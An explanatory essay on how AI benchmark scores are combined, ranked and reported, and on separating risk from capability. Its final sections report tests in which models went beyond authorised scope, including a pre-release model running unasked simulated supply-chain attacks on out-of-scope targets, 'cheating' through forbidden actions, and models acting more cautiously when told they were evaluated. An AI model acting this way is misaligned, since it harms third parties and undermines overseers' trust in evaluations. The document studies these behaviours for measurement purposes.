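These results depend heavily on how the formula treats a zero. A single zero would make the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaces it with a millionth of the full score. With a floor of 1% instead, GPT-5's final score would be about 36%. A few dozen memory tasks can't distinguish a true success rate of 1% from one of zero, so about 12 points of the result depend on an unmeasured value.

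Strict rules also require components of comparable difficulty. Fourati applies the measure to 17 benchmarks from Google's evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro. On those benchmarks, GPT-5.1 has a slightly higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2 against 56.5) but a lower harmonic mean (10.8 against 16.8). More than half of the harmonic gap comes from MathArena Apex, a set of hard contest problems on which GPT-5.1 scored 1.0% and Claude 1.6%. The harmonic mean gives most weight to the lowest scores, and a low score may only mean that the test was hard. Burnell and colleagues propose using percentiles against a human sample, which would put the components on a more comparable scale.

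The combined score also depends on how the components are divided. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning includes a zero for adaptation, and a weighted geometric mean within that domain would reduce it to 19%. Fourati therefore regards 24% as an upper bound. He also points out that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5 Pro's 18% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, but this is weak support for the lower figure because percentages on different tests have no common scale.

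### Tasks as voters

When scores are averaged, tasks with a wider spread of scores have more influence on the ranking. If models range from 20% to 90% on one task and from 85% to 90% on another, the first task largely determines the ranking. Some benchmarks avoid this by using only how the models rank on each task. They often report a win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins.

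Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat such a benchmark as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. They can then apply a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. With at least three tasks and three models, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

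- It works for every possible combination of task rankings.
- No single task always determines the result.
- If every task ranks one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two.

Win rates violate the last condition. In an example from Zhang and Hardt, nine tasks rank models A, B and C, and then model D joins:

| Number of tasks | Ranking before | Ranking after |
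|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

A and B are tied at first, with 10 wins each in 18 comparisons. Adding D gives B nine more wins and A six, because D loses to B on all nine tasks but beats A on three. B then leads 19 to 16, although every task still ranks A and B in the same order.

Head-to-head majorities avoid this problem because a third model can't affect them, but they can form a cycle. A beats B on six tasks, B beats C on seven, and C beats A on five, so no model comes first.

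Arrow's theorem doesn't cover averages or show how unstable a real benchmark is, so Zhang and Hardt measured instability on seven benchmarks that use averages and eleven that use win rates. Their diversity measure runs from 0, when all tasks rank the models identically, to 1, when the rankings are as varied as random ones. Sensitivity is how far the overall ranking can move after changes that shouldn't affect it. For win rates, they added lower-ranked models to a comparison of the top fifth. For averages, they replaced part of a task's answer key with random labels, which narrows the gaps between models but should preserve their order.

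Suppose model X scores 90% and model Y scores 60% on a two-option task, and X scores 60% and Y scores 80% on a second task. X leads on average, 75% to 70%. Randomising half of the first task's answer key lowers X's score on that task to 70% and Y's to 55%, so Y now leads on average, 67.5% to 65%.

More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive, with a correlation of 0.96 for averages and 0.61 for win rates. On SuperGLUE, a set of similar language tasks with a diversity of 0.13, the worst changes reversed the order of 12% of model pairs. On an early version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, with a diversity of 0.82, they reversed 54% of pairs.

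Narrowing the gaps between models' scores on a task has the same effect as giving the task less weight, which explains much of this result. The more the tasks differ in how they rank the models, the more the overall ranking depends on the weights. The figures are worst cases, because the search could leave as little as 1% of a task's labels intact, which nearly removes the task. When every task had to keep at least half of its labels, the share of reversed pairs on the leaderboard fell to 13%.

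An evaluator can check how much the weights matter by leaving out one component at a time. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, averages nine metrics for 13 models. Dropping any one metric changed the order of at most one of the 78 pairs of models, so a reader who chose different weights would still get nearly the same ranking.

### Replies to the voting problem

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) replies that real benchmarks don't produce every possible combination of rankings, so Arrow's first condition is too strong. The paper treats metrics as the voters and tests the idea on HELM MMLU, which has results for 23 models in 57 subjects. Cycles do occur in formal logic, where GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and answer length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and length. The researchers searched sets of three models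 and three metrics and found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

But some patterns of rankings rule cycles out. One is single-peakedness, which holds if there is a way to line up the models so that each metric's ratings peak at one point and fall away on either side. On a line from small to large models, for example, efficiency might peak at the small end and accuracy near the large end. With an odd number of such metrics, head-to-head majorities always give a consistent order.

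Majorities of metrics ranked the models consistently in 94% of the combinations of models and metrics that Gordienko and colleagues tried, compared with 67% for random rankings. The rate was 100% with three accuracy metrics and 81% with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics. The accuracy metrics are near-duplicates that differ mainly in how much extra text they allow, so the least diverse set of metrics was the most consistent. This fits Zhang and Hardt's trade-off, although the 81% rate shows that quite different criteria can often produce a coherent ranking.

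Near-duplicate metrics also have too much influence on the combined result. *Metritocracy* (2025) partly addresses this with a method for choosing a smaller set of metrics that still represents the rankings of the full set.

When majorities form a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether one model still beats every other. If none does, the evaluator can report the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, an online collection of machine-learning results, 40 gave a consistent ranking, another 21 had a clear winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 allowed a shorter list. A winner or a shorter list is often enough for a customer, who needs to choose a model and doesn't need a full ranking.

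Some differences in how tasks rank models may reflect the models' practice at each task more than their ability. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics questions, became more alike when every model trained on the task before the test. Training every model first makes comparisons fairer, but someone who will use a model as released needs its score without that training.

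Developers can also deliberately train a model on selected tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) works out how many datasets a developer would have to train on to put a model in first place. Under head-to-head majorities, each dataset counts as one vote, and training on a dataset where the model loses to a rival can switch that vote to the model. If the model loses on six of ten datasets, the developer would need to train it on two of those six for it to lead by six to four.

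### Three readings of the same answers

Before applying any of these rules, an evaluator has to turn answers into component scores. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that every way of doing this assumes a theory of capability. Average accuracy treats all items as equally informative. An item response model estimates ability using the difficulty and slope of each item. A skill-mastery model assumes each item requires certain skills and estimates which of them the system has.

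Suppose a test has six arithmetic items. Two need only addition, two need only subtraction and two need both. Model X passes only the two addition items. Model Y passes only one addition item and one subtraction item. For the item response reading, we assume that the addition items have a slope of 2 and the others have a slope of 1. For the skill reading, we assume that a model with the required skills fails an item 10% of the time, that a model without them guesses correctly 20% of the time, and that every combination of skills is equally likely before we see any results.

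| Reading | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Item response model (count weighted by slope) | 4 | 3 |
| Skill mastery | Addition only (95% likely) | Neither skill (47%), or just one (26% each) |

Only the last row is useful to a developer deciding what to teach X, but it depends on the assumed list of skills. Jo and Wilson tested seven open-weight models on eight tasks and analysed the same answers with two skill models. In the first, a failure to recommend suitable films counted against social reasoning. The second added world knowledge as a possible cause, and its estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher.

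Accuracy and the item response model mostly ranked the AI models in the same order, though they could give different results for a single model. One Qwen model had the same accuracy on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, but a higher estimated ability on the first because its items were harder. Jo and Wilson don't consider any theory correct in general. They recommend that evaluators state which one they use and, where feasible, check whether their conclusions hold under another.

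### When a subscore adds information

A subscore uses fewer items than the total, so it is usually noisier. In 2008 the statistician Shelby Haberman proposed that a subscore is worth reporting only if it gives a better estimate of a system's true score on the component than the total does. The true score is the average the system would get over an endless supply of similar items.

We can measure the quality of each estimate by how much of the variation in true component scores it accounts for. For the subscore, this share is its reliability. For the total, it is the squared correlation between the true component score and the true total, multiplied by the total's reliability. Suppose the subscore has a reliability of 0.75 and the total has a reliability of 0.95. If the true scores correlate at 0.9, the total accounts for 0.81 × 0.95 = 0.77 of the variation, so it predicts the true component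 score better than the subscore does. If they correlate at 0.8, the total accounts for only 0.61, and the subscore is worth reporting.

More items can change the result. If 20 items give a reliability of 0.6, the standard formula predicts 0.75 for 40 items, and 45 items would be just enough for the subscore to beat the total in the first case. When the total comes only from the other components, the test is simpler, and the subscore passes if its reliability is higher than its correlation with that total. The image version of Raven's matrices hardly correlated with the average of standard benchmarks, so it would pass even with poor reliability if that low correlation held up with more models.

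Haberman's criterion comes from educational testing, and few AI benchmark papers are likely to contain the figures it requires. Most of the papers Bean and colleagues surveyed compared results without uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Hardy and colleagues published reliabilities for their benchmark factors, but these come from small samples of items and describe what remains after removing the general factor, so they don't show which full benchmark scores would meet the criterion.

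Haberman's criterion also concerns only lasting differences between systems, not changes between versions of one system. A coding subscore could fail it because coding and the total correlate at 0.95 across a hundred models, yet a model's next version could still score 15 points lower on coding while its total rises. If every system scores zero on a component, the subscore's reliability is zero, but a customer who needs that ability should know about the zero scores. A subscore that fails the criterion is a poor basis for ranking systems, but evaluators still have reason to check it for losses.

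### How many items a component needs

An approximate 95% confidence interval for an accuracy of p on n items is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At 70% accuracy, this gives about ±13 percentage points for 50 items and ±3 for 1,000. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many items.

Rewording the same questions adds much less information than writing new ones. If an evaluator uses ten versions of each of 50 questions, and results on versions of the same question correlate at 0.8, the 500 answers give about as much information as 61 independent items. Jo and Wilson allow for this by resampling whole questions, with all their versions, when they calculate intervals.

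Accepting only one answer adds another source of noise to a component whose questions have several acceptable answers. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) shows that rankings on such tasks vary between runs, and warns that a total can hide this variation when it also includes tasks with one right answer.

Testing many components creates false alarms. If a system has not changed and an evaluator tests 20 independent components at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Testing each component at the 0.25% level brings this chance back to about 5%, but makes real losses harder to detect. If each component has 50 items and the results on a fifth of them change between versions, a score would have to drop by about 19 points, instead of 12, to count as a real loss.

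The highest and lowest scores are especially misleading. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that sorting models by score introduces a selection effect that individual models' error bars don't capture. If ten models had a true accuracy of 70% and independent errors on 50 items, the best of them would score about 80% on average. For the same reason, if one system had a true accuracy of 70% on each of 20 components, the minimum rule would give it about 58%.

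*SOTA or Luck?* develops a bootstrap for leaderboards, which repeatedly resamples the tasks to see how the results vary. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) favours giving each model a range of ranks, such as third to seventh, over an interval for its score. Its method does not yet combine several benchmarks.

### A layout for reporting

A useful report lets readers trace a total back to the items behind it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives each result a path with five levels: benchmark family, composite, benchmark, split and metric. For example, the path for "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" is the MATH family, the Artificial Analysis composite, the MATH-500 benchmark, the advanced mathematics split and the accuracy metric. The paper's platform also flags missing settings and incomplete documentation, and shows who reported a result and whether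 two results are comparable.

When the platform was applied to about 102,000 published results, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the 5% threshold in about half of the cases.

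Readers also need to know how many of a benchmark's items require each skill. *TS-Skill* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) labelled 100 questions from each of three benchmarks about time series, such as sensor readings. Ten of the questions from Time-MQA required combining evidence from separate periods, compared with 85 of those from SensorQA. A model that is weak at this would probably get a much higher total on Time-MQA. The paper's own benchmark tags each item with one, two or three skills, and some of the ten models tested had similar totals but different scores on individual skills.

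The table below combines these elements in an example of an invented upgrade. Both versions were tested on the same items, and a fifth of the results on each component differed between them. The developer set the loss limits before testing.

| Component | Items (share rated hard) | Old | New | Change (95% interval) | Loss limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 500 (30%) | 70% | 84% | +14 (+10 to +18) | 5 | Within limit |
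| Code editing | 1,000 (40%) | 70% | 71% | +1 (−2 to +4) | 5 | Within limit |
| Document recall | 50 (40%) | 76% | 72% | −4 (−16 to +8) | 5 | Undecided |
| Security review | 1,000 (50%) | 78% | 71% | −7 (−10 to −4) | 3 | Limit exceeded |
| Mean of the four skills | 2,550 | 73.5% | 74.5% | +1 (−2 to +4) | None | For information |
| Whole software tasks | 40 (50%) | 45% | 55% | +10 (−4 to +24) | 5 | Within limit |

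The mean and the whole-task score both rise, but the new version fails on security review. Document recall is undecided because 50 items are too few to rule out a loss of more than 5 points. Below the table, the developer would state which scaffold and settings both versions used, what a higher score means on each component, and whether another scoring method changes the result.

A component counts as within its limit only if its whole interval is, so a developer can't pass by running a small, noisy test. This rule needs no correction for the number of components, because the system has to pass all of them, and a system with a serious loss on any one has only a small chance of passing.

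Good upgrades may fail when every component has to pass. With a 5-point limit and a fifth of results changing, about 630 items give a system whose true score is unchanged an 80% chance of passing one component. Its chance of passing all of 20 independent components of that size is only 1%. Raising that to 80% would take about 1,440 items per component, or nearly 29,000 in all. Developers who can't run that many items should set limits only for the few components that would change the release decision, and report the others with intervals but no pass or fail verdict.

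Limits also depend on who will use the system. A company that never uses the model for security review might accept this upgrade, while a law firm might refuse it until someone has tested document recall on more items. If the developer publishes the item-level results, both can recalculate the table with their own weights and limits.

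## Whether risk can be scored separately from capability

An upgrade table with loss limits works when a higher score on each component is better. Scores that bear on risk are harder to interpret. If a new system is better at finding software vulnerabilities, it can help a company fix its own code, but it can also help an attacker. How much the danger grows depends on factors that a test of skill doesn't measure.

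### Four parts of a risk judgement

To judge the risk from a system, evaluators need to know what it can do, what it tends to do, how well its safeguards hold and who has access to it. Safeguards include classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers.

Suppose system X succeeds at a dangerous task in 80% of attempts, and its safeguards let through 1% of requests for help with it. System Y succeeds in only 4% of attempts, but its safeguards let through 20% of requests. With either system, a malicious request has a 0.8% chance of succeeding, so a single score for safety in use would be the same for both. But if someone stole both models and ran them without safeguards, the chance would be 80% for X and 4% for Y. Access also matters, because a thousand malicious requests to X would produce eight successes on average, while fifty would produce fewer than one.

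A benchmark of harmful requests can mix capability and safeguards in one score. If a system produces no working malicious software when asked, it may lack the skill, it may have declined, or a classifier may have blocked the answer, and the benchmark may count all three as safe. If the system lacked the skill, getting better at coding would lower its safety score even if it remained just as willing to refuse.

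Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 differ in only some of these parts. Anthropic describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. A test of the underlying model's maximum ability therefore applies to both, but evaluators have to test Fable 5 with its safeguards on to find out what an ordinary user could get from it.

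### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether common safety benchmarks measured anything besides general capability. "Safetywashing" is their term for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. Their method had three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, MATH and WinoGrande, and put them on a common scale.
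2. They took the first principal component, which captured 70.8% of the variance, as each model's capability score.
3. They scored the same models on safety benchmarks, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated the rank correlation with the capability score.

For comparison, pairs of capability benchmarks correlated at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.40 as low.

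| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Recognising ethical considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Questions used in research on supervising stronger models | GPQA | 0.78 |
| | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Handling misleading or altered text | ANLI | 0.82 |
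| | AdvGLUE | 0.66 |
| | AdvGLUE++ | 0.46 |
| Avoiding social bias | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 |
| Resisting prompts designed to defeat refusals | HarmBench, three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Behaving ethically in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not echoing the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | WMDP, three subjects | −0.81 to −0.88 |

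Scores on about half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability. Most of these scores correlated similarly with training compute, so a developer could raise them simply by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of ethical knowledge may track capability while tests of ethical behaviour don't, but they warn against relying on such distinctions without measuring the correlations.

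Small differences between tests can change how strongly scores correlate with capability. BBQ also has questions whose answer is in the passage, and scores on those correlated with capability at 0.77. An accuracy figure that combines both kinds of question would therefore measure reading and reasoning as well as bias, which may help explain why Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy tracked reasoning benchmarks.

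The scoring formula can have the same effect. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure, averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. A model that is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time but always gives 80% confidence is less well calibrated, yet it has a better Brier score of 0.10. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with performance on the Brier score, but 0.20 with performance on a measure that compares only confidence with accuracy.

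### Incentives and information

Ren and colleagues were mainly concerned with incentives. They consider WMDP fairly safe from safetywashing because its score falls as models become more capable, so nobody can improve it just by training a larger model. But a correlation of −0.88 also means that capability predicts the score very well, so the score may add little if a model's general capability is already known. The bias tests could add more information because their correlations are closer to zero, although a test that measured nothing would also have a correlation near zero.

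A high correlation between safety and capability scores doesn't prove that the safety test measures only capability. The companies that train the most capable models may also spend the most on safety training, which would make both scores rise together. Researchers can address this by comparing safety methods on the same model, which keeps capability roughly fixed. Ren and colleagues think a norm of controlling for capability is too weak to rely on, because researchers in one field proposed measures that did so and later work moved away from them.

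The dividing line of 0.40 is also imprecise. With 26 models, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.69, which includes the average correlation between two capability benchmarks. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have changed their safety training since, so the individual correlations may no longer hold. The results are still good evidence that a benchmark's label doesn't show what it measures.

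### Three factors in eight safety tests

In the largest later analysis, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether safety benchmarks measure one thing or several. They ran up to 192 language models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items, then removed the items on which every model got the same result, leaving 5,067. They fitted an item response model to each benchmark, which gave each language model up to eight ability estimates. Of the 192 models, 169 had responses on every benchmark, and the factor analysis used the 134 of these that also had a valid score on every remaining item.

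A single factor explained 47% of the variance in these estimates, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. On the comparative fit index, two factors reached 0.88, below the usual threshold of 0.95, and three reached 0.97. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named the three factors after the benchmarks that define them:

| Factor | Benchmarks | How the benchmarks score responses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, and OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction | Language models as judges |
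| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity measure; a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching set phrases |

The evidence for more than one factor is stronger than the evidence for exactly three. Like Epoch AI, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared their results with random data to decide how many factors to keep. One version of this method gave three factors, but another, based on principal components, gave only two. When they fitted all the items together, two factors also scored best on a criterion that penalises complexity. Predictions for held-out models improved greatly with a second factor, less than half as much with a third, and only slightly with a fourth. They conclude that at least two factors are robust.

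The third factor may also reflect the scoring method. It groups AdvBench with Health-ORSC, the only other benchmark that scores responses by matching phrases. AdvBench would be expected to fall in the refusal group because, like HarmBench, it tests whether models refuse harmful requests. Desai and colleagues found that answer format had a similar effect on capability tests. Scoring AdvBench's responses with HarmBench's judge would help show whether contextual harm is a separate quality.

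The analysis didn't include a capability score, so it doesn't show that any of the factors is separate from capability. Truthfulness is the most doubtful case, because TruthfulQA had a correlation of 0.81 with capability in the earlier study. Truthfulness had a correlation of only 0.01 with refusal strictness, so how strictly a model refuses barely predicts whether its answers are true.

### Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones

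OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless questions that look harmful, and a model passes by answering them. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench reward refusing harmful requests. Ability on those two benchmarks correlated at 0.89, and each had a correlation between −0.67 and −0.77 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard. Models that refuse harmful requests more often therefore tend to refuse these harmless questions more often too.

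Averaging the two kinds of test hides this trade-off. In the table below, strictness is the average refusal rate over harmful and harmless requests, and the last column uses two tests of harmful requests and one of harmless requests:

| Invented model | Refuses harmful requests | Answers harmless requests | Average of the two | Strictness | Average of three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 70% | 90% | 80% | 40% | 77% |
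| Strict | 95% | 65% | 80% | 65% | 85% |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| Ideal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The lenient and strict models have the same average on two tests, although a hospital and a children's education company would have good reasons to choose different models. Adding a second test of harmful requests puts the strict model 8 points ahead, though neither model has changed. A developer could raise the lenient model's three-test average by making it refuse more of everything. If its score rose 20 points on each test of harmful requests and fell 20 points on the test of harmless ones, its average would rise by about 7 points.

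Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the plain average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard is hard to estimate with a short test. Their ranking of models from 25 chosen items had a correlation of 0.79 with the full ranking. The correlation rose to 0.96 when they reversed OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing a harmless question counted as a pass.

The reversed score measures strictness, so a model that refuses everything would rank first. The plain average of one harmful and one harmless test depends on the gap between a model's refusal rates on the two. That gap is closer to what a customer wants, even if it takes more items to measure. Reporting the two rates separately avoids choosing between these scores. The negative correlation describes only existing models, so it doesn't prove that a developer can't improve both rates.

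### Measuring what a system tends to do

Refusal strictness is a propensity, and too much of it can be as harmful as too little. Ordinary item response models can't represent this because in them more ability always helps. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, replaces their rising curve with one that rises and then falls. Each item has an ideal range for the propensity, and a system does well on the item if its propensity is within that range.

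One of their examples offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the $30 gamble is best. A system that is too averse to risk takes the $10, and one that is too reckless takes the $500 gamble. The formula is:

P(success) = A × σ(a × (θ − lower limit)) × σ(a × (upper limit − θ))

Here θ is the system's risk aversion, a is the slope and A scales the curve so that it reaches 1 in the middle of the band. For this item, the band runs from −3 to 1. With a basic slope of 1, which the method increases for narrow bands, the chance of choosing well is 100% at a risk aversion of −1, 90% at 0, 54% at 1 and 4% at 3. If the band has no upper limit, the formula becomes the ordinary item response curve with a slope.

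Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested twelve models on four propensities: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of answering beyond one's knowledge. For each propensity, they wrote roughly 250 three-option questions, easy enough that models would rarely fail for lack of skill, and had GPT-4.1 estimate each question's ideal band. They ran each model without a system prompt (standing instructions for the whole conversation) and with seven different ones, one neutral and six that pushed the model in one direction or the other.

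Without a prompt, the models differed considerably. Llama 3.2 scored −2.79, which means it was very willing to take risks, while a small DeepSeek model scored 1.10, which means it was averse to them. For most combinations of model and propensity, the estimates correlated with the prompts at 0.9 or more. This suggests that the method measures something real, but also that a propensity score applies only to the instructions used in the test. A company that deploys the model with a different system prompt may get a different propensity.

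The researchers also tested whether propensities help predict success when capability demands are already known. On six existing benchmarks, adding propensity ratings raised AUROC by 0.019 for benchmarks the predictor had not seen, with gains for ten of the twelve models. For benchmarks it had seen, the gain was 0.0015 and not statistically significant. These gains are small, and because the outcome was success on ordinary tasks, they don't show that propensity scores predict harm.

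In a follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) extend the method to propensities closer to safety. They supply rubrics and 8,376 synthetic items for 28 propensities, including altruism, need for power and Machiavellianism. To check the labels, they gave a second language model only the rubric and the item and had it assign a band. Its answer matched the intended band exactly for 30.5% of items and was within one level at both ends for 83.2%. This check doesn't estimate any system's propensity, so the battery is still a set of materials for future tests.

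A propensity score is also misleading if a system behaves differently during a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues simulated this by telling models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When the models became cautious only on certain items, a statistical check for improbable patterns of answers flagged at least 80% of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. The check caught only 35% of runs in which the models became cautious on every item, but adding a comparison with earlier ability estimates raised detection to at least 94%. The researchers didn't test models trained to evade such checks.

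### Releases and system cards in 2026

OpenAI first based its decisions about GPT-6 Astra on the model's capability. In August 2026, the company said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI later reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. In case Astra had seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recent vulnerabilities, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

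OpenAI responded partly by limiting access, which reduced the risk without changing what the model could do. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got the model first, and only a small group of trusted testers would get its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities.

Evidence about what Astra tends to do is mixed. OpenAI states in the system card that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol does. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports OpenAI's figures from one test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

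AISI's results suggest the opposite. On 28 September 2026, AISI published an evaluation of unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it depends on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The models carried out the attacks without being asked, entirely in simulation and with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The percentages would fit 14 and 3 runs out of 48. If those were the counts, a rough 95% interval for the difference would be 8 to 37 percentage points, so chance would be unlikely to explain it.

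Both sets of results can be correct. AISI tested an earlier version of Astra in a different situation and counted completed attacks, which require skill as well as a tendency to go out of scope. If both models attempted such an attack in 30% of runs, and Astra succeeded in 97% of its attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 21%, the completion rates would be about 29% and 6%. The models would then differ in capability but not in propensity. To separate the two, evaluators would have to report attempts as well as completions.

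AISI did count attempts in another set of cybersecurity tests, where it defined cheating as any forbidden or out-of-scope action that a model took to reach its goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol now has rates of 48%, 12.6% and 6.3% on three tests of going out of scope. None of these is its general rate of disobedience, because the tests differ in what they give the model an incentive to do and in what they count.

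Unclear instructions can also raise the rate of unsanctioned actions. In an earlier AISI evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol took two such actions while trying to get into a simulated network. OpenAI notes that the instructions named several systems as out of scope but didn't explain how the agents could use the open internet, an omission AISI identified as a possible contributing cause.

OpenAI's decision on the next model appears to have been about propensity. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, said that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Limiting access to trusted users would help less with this problem, because a well-meaning user can also trigger an unauthorised action.

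Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also reports capability and alignment separately. It states that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5 and shows no new concerning alignment properties. Both statements are necessary because a model with no new abilities could still be more dangerous if it were more inclined to misuse the ones it has.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model doesn't advance Anthropic's capability frontier, but that its alignment risk, though very low, is higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. Sonnet 5 may not have worse tendencies than those models, because it is also more capable, so the same tendencies could do more damage.

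### Testing whether a risk score adds information

A risk score adds information if it improves predictions of harmful behaviour for systems whose capability is already known. The outcome has to come from somewhere other than the test itself, such as the rate of unauthorised actions in a later, more realistic trial. Suppose capability correlates at 0.7 with that rate and so explains 49% of its variation. Four invented safety scores, on which higher means safer, could then give these results:

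| Safety score | Correlation with capability | Correlation with harmful actions | Variation explained by capability and the score together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.56 | 49% |
| B | 0.8 | 0.30 | 68% |
| C | 0.1 | 0.07 | 49% |
| D | 0.1 | −0.30 | 63% |

Scores A and C add nothing, although A tracks capability closely and C hardly does. Score B is the most informative of the four. Among equally capable systems, those that score as safer on B do less harm. Across all systems, those that score as safer take more harmful actions, because more capable systems score higher on B and also do more harm. The correlation with capability that Ren and colleagues recommend reporting is therefore useful for detecting safetywashing, but it can't show whether a score helps to predict harm.

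A study would need about 20 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting a relationship as strong as B's. It would need about 86 to have the same chance of detecting a weaker one, with a correlation of 0.3 among equally capable systems. Few developers train frontier models, and many open-weight models are variants of one another, so it would be hard to find enough independent models.

Evaluators can learn more from a single model by changing one thing at a time. Switching off the classifiers should change the safeguard score but not the underlying model's capability score. A system prompt that encourages caution should change the propensity score, while extra training in security should raise the capability score. If the extra training also changed the propensity score, evaluators would need to find out whether the model had become more inclined to break rules or only better at doing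 so. They could measure how often the model succeeds at a simulated attack when instructed to carry it out and how often it attempts the same attack unasked, then compare how the two rates change after training.
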